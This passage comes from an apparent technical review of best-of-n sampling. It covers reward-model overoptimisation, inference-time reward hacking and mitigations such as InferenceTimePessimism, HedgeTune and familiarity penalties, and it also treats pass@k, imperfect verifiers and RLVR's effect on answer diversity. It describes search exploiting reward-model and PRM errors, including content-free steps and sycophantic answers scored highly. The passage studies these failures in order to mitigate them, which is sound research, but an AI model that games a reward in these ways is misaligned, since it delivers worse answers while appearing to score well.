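Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, uses separate settings for the two jobs. The number of samples, n, controls the search, and a regularisation strength, η, controls how much the score can influence the choice. The algorithm aims at the policy with the highest expected proxy reward after a penalty of η times half the χ² divergence. That policy gives each answer the probability

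π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − t) / η)

where t is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores below t is never chosen. Above t, an answer's weight, the factor that multiplies its original probability, rises in a straight line with its score.

The algorithm samples from this policy without training it:

1. It draws n answers from the reference policy and scores them.
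2. It finds the threshold t at which the average weight of these answers is 1.
3. It goes through a second set of n answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could give. It returns the first answer it accepts.
4. If it accepts none, it returns one more random answer from the reference policy.

The experiments differed slightly from this. They used the same answers for both stages, and when the algorithm accepted nothing, they fell back on ordinary best-of-n.

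The table shows the weights of four answers, with scores that can range from 0 to 1.

| Score | Weight at η = 0.5 | Weight at η = 0.1 | Weight at η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

At η = 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 and the largest possible weight is (1 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 5. The algorithm therefore accepts the top answer with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 1/5. At η = 0.02, it can return only the top answer, as best-of-4 would.

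Raising n makes the estimate of t more accurate and acceptance more likely, but it doesn't change the algorithm's target policy. In the earlier example, with η = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.5 and a correct answer has a weight of about 10. The overrated answer has a weight of 10.2, so its probability rises from 0.01% to about 0.1% and stays there. The algorithm would return a correct answer about 99.9% of the time, even at values of n where best-of-n mostly fails. The problem would return only if η were very small.

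Once n exceeds roughly (1/η) · log(1/(ηε)), the guarantee matches χPO's up to constant factors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best η is about 0.003, which gives a bound of about 0.09, compared with 0.31 for best-of-n at its best n. Reaching the lower bound takes about 3,300 samples instead of 440. Huang and colleagues proved that some of the extra sampling is unavoidable, because any method needs at least about 1/ε samples to match the best possible guarantee. Accuracy can still fall to the guaranteed level as n rises, but not below it.

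The number of samples that rejection sampling needs depends on the largest weight. With an ordinary KL penalty, that weight can grow exponentially with 1/η, which would make rejection sampling impractical. With the χ² penalty, it can grow only roughly in proportion to 1/η.

#### Results with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with small language models and four reward models. They generated about 20,000 answers to each prompt and repeatedly drew subsets from them. The table gives results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy from that of a single random answer, so +100% means accuracy doubled.

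| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-based, 3B | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-n did worse than a random answer in 9 of the 11 combinations of language model and task, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented most of this loss in quality. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n scored higher than InferenceTimePessimism in 14 of 22 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best η for each case but fixed n at 8,192.

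Huang and colleagues expected little difference on these tasks because best-of-n has a stronger guarantee when answers are either right or wrong. They also looked at how each reward model scored one language model's answers to a single GSM8K problem. ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so a larger sample could only help, and limiting the influence of such a score would discard useful information.

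They suggest that grading whole proofs instead of final answers would show a larger benefit, but they did not test this. A small trial on open-ended instructions, with 128 prompts and GPT-4o-mini as judge, was too noisy to show a difference between the two methods.

As with χPO, a developer can't determine which η to use from the guarantee. In the experiments, a range of values reduced the decline, but avoiding it completely usually required tuning η against correct answers.

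### Softer selection and random sample sizes

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied two other ways to vary the strength of selection. The first, soft best-of-n, comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r̂/T), where T is the temperature. At a very high temperature, all n answers have nearly the same chance of being picked. As T approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. With T = 0.2, answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have chances of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%.

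Soft best-of-n lets a developer weaken the selection while keeping n large, but it requires two settings. The second method, best-of-Poisson, needs only one, the mean μ of a Poisson distribution. It draws a random number from that distribution, samples that many answers plus one, and returns the highest-scoring answer. It samples μ + 1 answers on average, and because μ can be any positive number, it can optimise more gently than best-of-2.

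The random sample size makes the result resemble the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Let u be an answer's percentile on the proxy reward, from 0 to 1. The winner falls below u only if the guaranteed answer and all the extra ones do, which has probability u · e^(−μ(1−u)). Differentiating gives the winner's density:

(1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1−u))

When the reward is the percentile itself, the exact solution has a density proportional to e^(u/η), which rises similarly. Khalaf and colleagues calculated that, for the same average proxy reward, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the exact solution. A developer can therefore imitate RLHF policies with many penalty strengths without training any of them.

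However, optimising the proxy efficiently does not correct its errors. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose and fell under best-of-Poisson much as it did under best-of-n.

### What the theorem on reward hacking proves

According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the average of any bounded true reward either moves in only one direction as optimisation strengthens or has a single turning point. The theorem covers any method with a single setting for the strength of optimisation, provided that a stronger setting steadily shifts probability towards answers with higher proxy scores. Formally, the ratio of an answer's density at a stronger setting to its density at a weaker one must rise with the score. The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting must also rise with the score and be continuous in it.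 Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson meet these conditions.

The true reward can therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls only a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, so the theorem doesn't make hacking inevitable in every case, although its title suggests otherwise.

The theorem also appears to be too broad. Suppose answers are correct if their proxy score is in the bottom 30% or between the 90th and 99.5th percentiles, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer with probability

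0.3^n + 0.995^n − 0.9^n

This is 40% at n = 1, 27% at n = 2, 82% at n = 30 and 8% at n = 500, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n when average quality, plotted against the proxy percentile, changes direction no more than once. This condition reasonably describes many reward models, which are informative over most of their range and misleading at the top.

### Choosing n with HedgeTune

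Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to find the best setting. Their procedure, HedgeTune, starts with a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. For best-of-n, it then estimates how the average true reward changes with n and searches for the point where the change is zero:

∫ r*(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

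Here r*(u) is the true reward of answers at percentile u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. HedgeTune solves the equation with a standard root-finding method and rounds the result to a whole number.

For example, suppose r*(u) = u − u²⁰/2. Quality then follows the percentile closely over most of the range but drops to 0.5 at the top. The average quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 20)), which rises from 0.48 for a single answer to a peak of 0.75 at about n = 8, then falls to 0.57 at n = 100.

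For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and looks for the temperature at which proxy percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected answers. Lowering the temperature strengthens the preference for higher scores, which improves quality until that temperature is reached and reduces it afterward. Best-of-Poisson has a similar condition for μ.

Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and made the proxy correct except among the top-scoring summaries, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when the error affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They also used the synthetic design of Coste and colleagues, with proxy reward models of 44 million parameters. When the true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen n or μ gave the peak reward,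 and soft best-of-n also reached the peak without declining at larger n. When the proxy was misleading from the start, it was best to ignore it.

HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true-reward labels, from people or from a more reliable model that is too expensive to use on every sample. The labels are collected only once and work for every n, but they have to include enough high-scoring answers. Best-of-1,000 usually returns an answer from the top fraction of a percent, and 1,000 labelled answers contain only about one from the top 0.1%. HedgeTune also chooses n from an average over prompts, so its choice can be too high for some prompts and too low for others. Since the true reward may change direction more than once as n grows, a developer should compare the estimated reward over the whole range of n instead of relying on the first root.

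### Caution, a penalty on unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. Their method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. This reward encourages exploration, because bad predictions suggest that the situation is new. In best-of-n, bad predictions suggest that the reward model's score is less reliable.

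The method needs a second network, called the predictor. The reward model stays fixed, and its first ten layers turn each answer into a list of numbers. The predictor learns to produce the same numbers from the same text. Yu and colleagues trained it on the language model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, so it needed no labels of correctness. It should make small errors on typical answers and larger ones on unusual answers. The score for best-of-n then becomes

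r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted numbers − actual numbers‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the prediction error on the same scale before combining them. Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the answer with the reward model.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B to write the answers and an OpenAssistant reward model to score them. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

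| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

At n = 512, the penalty raised accuracy by almost 10 percentage points on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it prevented much of the collapse, although accuracy still fell well below its peak.

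On the two harder benchmarks, selecting the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked even better than combining the reward score with the penalty for unfamiliarity. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model was too unreliable on these benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answer it scored highest out of 512 was wrong more than 98% of the time, so including its score made the choice worse. On GSM8K, where the score was somewhat informative, the combination did slightly better than the penalty alone.

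The success of the penalty alone doesn't mean that familiarity is a good measure of correctness. The penalty can reject damaged or badly formatted answers, but it doesn't favor an unusually good solution over an ordinary one. On a problem that the model rarely solves, the correct answer may be among the least familiar.

Some of the gain probably came from formatting. The prompt told the model to put its final number after a row of hash signs, and Yu and colleagues note that many answers to easy problems contained the right number but not in this format. The penalty tends to reject such answers. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required ending first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A simple format check might have produced part of the same improvement, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of formatting from the rest of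 the gain.

Other tests on GSM8K support parts of the design. As the penalty's share of the combined score rose from 0 to 0.8, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% to 81.0%, and values of 0.6 and above all worked well. When the predictor imitated a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at n = 512. A predictor that imitated the reward model more accurately gave slightly worse results, apparently because it also predicted unusual answers well.

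Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting, where answers are normally distributed points and the reward model is exactly right along some directions but can be wrong along the others. Penalizing the unreliable directions removes the reward hacking, and the ratio of the selected answer's quality to that of the best answer in the sample approaches 1 as n grows. The proof assumes that the predictor's errors occur in the same places as the reward model's errors. The main thing a developer would need to know is whether this holds for a real reward model.

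The experiments leave that question mostly open. A 3-billion-parameter language model and an older reward model are enough to show that best-of-n can decline badly and that a familiarity penalty can help when it does. Yu and colleagues also tested two newer reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family on GSM8K. Accuracy still fell at large n, so the decline isn't confined to old reward models, but these newer models had only about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

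Larger reward models may make different mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Fein and colleagues tested gave correct answers lower scores when they included a few words of doubt, and it sometimes favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. Such answers look ordinary, so a predictor trained on typical answers might give them little or no penalty. With ArmoRM, the largest reward model in Huang and colleagues' experiments, plain best-of-n still gave large gains at 8,192 samples. A penalty would have had fewer errors to correct there and could instead have rejected good answers for being unusual.

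## What repeated sampling gains, and what limits it

Best-of-n with a learned reward fails when the reward model picks a bad answer from a set that contains good ones. In general, repeated sampling works only if the language model produces a correct answer at least once and the developer has a way to recognise it. More samples make a correct answer more likely to appear, but they often do little to help the developer recognise it.

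### Finding a correct answer

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p and its samples are independent, all k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one correct answer is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one sample is correct | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | ~100% | ~100% |
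| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | ~100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Benchmarks report the average of pass@k over many prompts, and putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong result. For example, a model might get 10% of single answers right on each of two benchmarks. On the first, every prompt has p = 10%. On the second, half the prompts have p = 19.9% and the other half have p = 0.1%.

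| Samples (k) | Equal prompts | Unequal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | ~100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 82% |

The model soon solves the easier prompts in the second benchmark, and further samples then help only with the hard ones. This is why measured curves often keep rising slowly over thousands of samples, long after the point where the formula for a single prompt predicts they will level off.

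To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw N samples per prompt, with N at least as large as k, and count the C correct ones. They then compute the chance that k samples picked at random from the N include at least one correct one, which is 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k). With 2 correct samples out of 10, pass@5 is 78%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 2/10, gives 67%, and on average it underestimates the true value.

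In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured these curves with up to 10,000 samples per problem. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains real bug reports from software projects.

| Model and task | Fewer samples | More samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CodeContests | 0.02% (k = 1) | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 0.27% (k = 1) | 57% (k = 10,000) |
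| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 82.9% (k = 100) | 98.4% (k = 10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (k = 1) | 56% (k = 250) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of the issues. Sampling a cheap model repeatedly could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models and prices are now out of date. More sampling did not always help, and none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

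A high pass@k can overstate ability when the checker looks only at the final answer. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a base model reached a pass@8192 of 93.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 blind guesses would include the right number on almost every problem. Models don't guess blindly, and reading their solutions shows how often they reach a correct answer by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama 3 8B's correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them.

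### The ceiling set by imperfect verifiers

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so in formal mathematics a higher pass@k means more solved problems. Unit tests and language model judges sometimes accept wrong answers, which limits what repeated sampling can achieve.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing an accepted correct answer and an 8% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If the developer resamples until the verifier accepts something, the result is correct with probability 0.20 / 0.28, or 71%, after 3.6 attempts on average. A larger budget doesn't change this, because every attempt has the same odds. In general, if the verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers:

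accuracy after acceptance = p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

| Correct answers (p) | Accuracy after acceptance, f = 10% | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 71% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 34% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 9% | 9.2 |

To reach 95% accuracy with p = 20%, the verifier could accept at most about 1.3% of wrong answers. Rejecting correct answers also lowers accuracy if the verifier accepts some wrong ones. If the verifier in the first example rejected half the correct answers, accuracy after acceptance would fall from 71% to 56%. With a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed.

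In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether an accepted program was correct. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the original tests. For several of them, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of resampling against those tests could close the gap.

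A developer also ends up with more wrong programs as the number of attempts grows, because the tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues measured this mix for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks were easy for the model, with 87% of its programs correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted all the correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the results these values give for a developer who stops at the first accepted program.

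| Attempt | Chance of getting this far | Tests accept a correct program | Tests accept a wrong program | Correct share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

One attempt finishes most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted program is usually wrong. A single attempt gives a correct program 56% of the time, a wrong one 11% of the time, and no accepted program otherwise. Unlimited attempts give a correct program 72% of the time and a wrong one 28%.

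Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model at all. Stroebl and colleagues resampled from 200 real programs per task, assuming that an error did four times as much harm as a success did good. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

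These exercises are simple by current standards, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. Better tests would raise the ceiling, and Stroebl and colleagues left open how tests written by language models would compare. Brown and colleagues found a different verifier problem in SWE-bench Lite, where 11.3% of issues had tests that could give different results for the same program.

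### Voting, reward models and step-by-step search

Many tasks have no unit tests or proof checker, so the developer needs another way to choose among the samples. Majority voting takes the most common final answer and needs no scorer. Suppose the correct answer appears in 30% of samples. A large vote will almost always be right if no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, but almost always wrong if one wrong answer appears in 35%, even though a single sample would be right 30% of the time. With many samples, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of prompts on which the correct answer is the most common one. Voting also helps little with essays or advice, where no two answers are the same.

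Reward models can in principle find a rare correct answer, but they did not do this well in Brown and colleagues' experiments. The experiments compared three ways of choosing among Llama 3 8B's answers to MATH problems, which were voting, a vote weighted by reward, and picking the answer scored highest by ArmoRM, the reward model that gave large gains in Huang and colleagues' tests of best-of-n. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer (pass@k) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement by any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 samples, that method still missed an available correct answer on more than half the problems.

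Another approach scores a solution while the model is still writing it. A process reward model (PRM) estimates after each reasoning step how likely the solution is to end in a correct answer. Beam search uses these estimates to choose which partial solutions to continue. With a budget of 16, for example, the model writes 16 first steps, the PRM keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each, which again makes 16. In lookahead search, the model writes a few steps ahead before the PRM scores each partial solution, which uses more of the budget.

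Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared these methods on 500 MATH questions using PaLM 2, an older Google model. They gave each method the same budget of up to 256 generated answers. Their version of best-of-n added up the PRM's scores for samples with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst for a given amount of compute. Snell and colleagues attribute this to search exploiting the PRM. Some solutions it found ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, while others were only one or two steps long.

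The pattern depended on the question's difficulty, measured by how often the model solved it in 2,048 samples. On the easiest 40% of questions, beam search got worse as its budget increased, while best-of-n did not. On the next 40%, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest 20%. On easy questions, most samples are already good, so a stronger search mainly finds the PRM's errors. On harder questions, the model rarely finds a correct solution without guidance, and the PRM helps more than its errors hurt.

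Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each level of difficulty and nearly matched or beat best-of-64 with 16 generations. This fourfold reduction doesn't count the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty, so it shows what a developer could gain if estimating difficulty took little computation. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best method depends on the model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. With well-chosen settings, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, though the larger model did not get the same extra computation.

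Snell and colleagues also trained a model to revise its own answers one after another. This worked slightly better than sampling the same number of answers independently. But when the model revised correct answers, it turned about 38% of them into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote still had to choose among the revisions. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones.

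Methods that use the same amount of compute can take different amounts of time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that extending a single answer used tokens more efficiently than majority voting on MATH-500. But because majority voting generated its answers in parallel, it could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

### Loss of variety after post-training

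Post-training improves a single answer, but it can also make a model's answers more alike, which reduces the benefit of sampling again. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF models coped better with inputs unlike their training data than models fine-tuned on demonstrations did, but gave less varied outputs.

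Pass@k can improve even when a model's answers become less varied. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/η) on every prompt, or by 148 when η = 0.2. With that η, a 1% chance of a correct answer would rise to 60%, and a 0.01% chance would rise to 1.5%. Pass@k would improve at every k on any prompt that the model already had some chance of solving.

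Real training has to find correct answers by sampling. If it draws eight answers to a prompt with p = 1%, all eight are wrong 92% of the time. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, then gives every answer an advantage of zero and learns nothing from the prompt. Meanwhile, updates from other prompts keep changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model with two kinds of solution to show how training can settle on the wrong kind before sampling the rare correct one. The paper therefore predicts that losses will be concentrated on prompts the base model solves only occasionally.

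### Whether base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute over how far RLVR improves reasoning. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

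Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's solutions to AIME problems it rarely solved. Five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution.

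In their own controlled runs, the effect was smaller and grew with longer training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
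| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, single answers were far better and pass@256 had barely changed. Three of the other five algorithms tested slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The model was losing solutions that a developer would have found only by sampling many times. This isn't overoptimisation in the earlier sense, because the quality of a single answer was still rising.

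Simple remedies didn't remove the gap. Raising the trained model's temperature, which makes its sampling more random, recovered only part of the loss. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of eight during training helped slightly.

*The Invisible Leash* reports six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which the trained versions could still solve about 93% to 99% of the problems their base models could. They also solved some new problems, but fewer than they lost. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ProRL, which had unusually long training, solved 96% of hard graph-colouring problems in one attempt, against 12% for its base model. On leg-counting problems, it scored 28% against the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024 attempts. With 8,192 attempts, it solved 83.3% of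 AIME 2024 problems and the base model solved 93.3%, a difference of only three problems on a test where guessing can succeed.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such crossovers could be due to chance. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k don't show whether two curves cross. Yang required statistical evidence, across all values of k at once, that the trained model was ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, one met this standard narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing so many models. The evidence for crossovers was therefore weak, but this doesn't rule out that the models had lost something.

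The limit on answer length also affected the outcome. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, ran out of space in 12.2% of its answers, while its base model did so in 30.6%. The curves didn't cross at that limit, which hid part of what the base model could do. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, and the crossing was statistically clear at 32,000.

Yang then ran a cleaner comparison, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR and ProRL both fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 samples. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss with up to 128 samples. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model near 200 samples and stayed behind up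 to 4,096, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. The effect is therefore real in small models but not universal, and it remains uncertain for larger ones.

The whole deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but the trained model never did. For example, the base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. Across the models, among problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, those that the trained model could still solve typically became two to seven times easier. On the problems it never solved, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, and in most cases it still failed when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from.

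A few such failures are enough to make the curves cross. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems 1% of the time. If training raises that rate to 5% on 97 of them and lowers it to zero on the other three, the trained model is almost five times as accurate with a single answer. But its pass@k can never exceed 97%, and the base model overtakes it at about 350 samples.

A developer needs a nearly perfect verifier to benefit from that lead. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and just 1% of wrong ones, resampling until it accepts an answer gives the base model 50% accuracy on these problems and the trained model 82%. Training raises the accuracy that resampling can reach on the 97 problems, because a larger share of the accepted answers are correct. This gain far outweighs the loss of the other three problems.

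## Moving the cost of sampling into training

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers for every request. A developer can instead use extra compute once, by training the model until a single answer is about as good as the best of n. Which option uses less compute in total depends mainly on how many requests the model will serve.

If answers are 500 tokens long, best-of-16 generates 8,000 tokens per request and a trained model generates 500, so the trained model saves 7,500. If training uses as much compute as generating T tokens, the savings equal the training compute after T/7,500 requests. For T = 3 billion, that takes 400,000 requests. Compared with best-of-4, the trained model saves only 1,500 tokens per request, so it takes 2 million requests to save as much compute as the same training used.

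This calculation leaves out the reward model, which has to read all 16 answers, another 8,000 tokens. If reading a token took as much compute as generating one, the break-even point would fall from 400,000 requests to about 194,000. Reading usually takes less compute, so the true figure lies between the two. The calculation also leaves out latency. Even when the 16 answers are generated in parallel, the user has to wait for the slowest one and then for the scoring.

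Other factors that the calculation omits favour sampling. A developer who improves the reward model can use it for best-of-n the same day, whereas a trained model needs another training run. If the developer retrains every three months, each run has three months to save as much compute as it used. Training also prepares the model for a particular set of prompts, while best-of-n compares answers to the prompt the user sent. The calculation also assumes that the trained model matches best-of-16. If it only matches best-of-4, the developer could have had the same quality by sampling four answers, and the 2-million figure applies.

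### Reinforcement learning against best-of-64 in WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) includes an early comparison of sampling and reinforcement learning. The baseline was a 175-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations of web research. When a reward model chose the best of 64 baseline answers, people preferred that answer to a single baseline answer 68% of the time. When the baseline was instead trained further with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred a single answer from the resulting model 58% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore recovered 8 of the 18 percentage points that sampling gained over an even 50%.

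Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-n had an advantage partly because its 64 attempts could visit more websites. They also suggest that, because most of the reward model's training comparisons came from the baseline and best-of-n, reinforcement learning may have found the model's errors more easily. Reinforcement learning also depends on settings that need tuning.

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 sampling was little better than best-of-64 alone, because both methods optimised the same flawed reward model and reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied. The researchers proposed adapting reinforcement learning to improve best-of-n performance directly, which later work has done.

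They also compared sampling more answers with using a larger model. For a fixed inference budget, a moderate amount of sampling was worthwhile, but a large amount was not. The efficient combinations they chose were 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from the largest.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

In WebGPT, PPO trained the model to earn a high reward rather than to match the distribution of answers that best-of-64 produces. Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile rank u by n·u^(n−1), as calculated in the first section. Newer methods train the model to match the resulting distribution, π_BoN.

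Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that the best-of-n distribution is also the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective when the reward is log u and η is 1/(n − 1). Best-of-16 therefore corresponds to η = 0.067. The logarithm mainly discourages bad answers. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th raises the reward by 0.69, compared with less than 0.10 for moving from the 90th to the 99th.

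Only the ranking of answers matters, so an absurdly high score has no more effect than any other score that ranks first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking less likely. Using only the ranking does not help when the reward model wrongly ranks an answer first.

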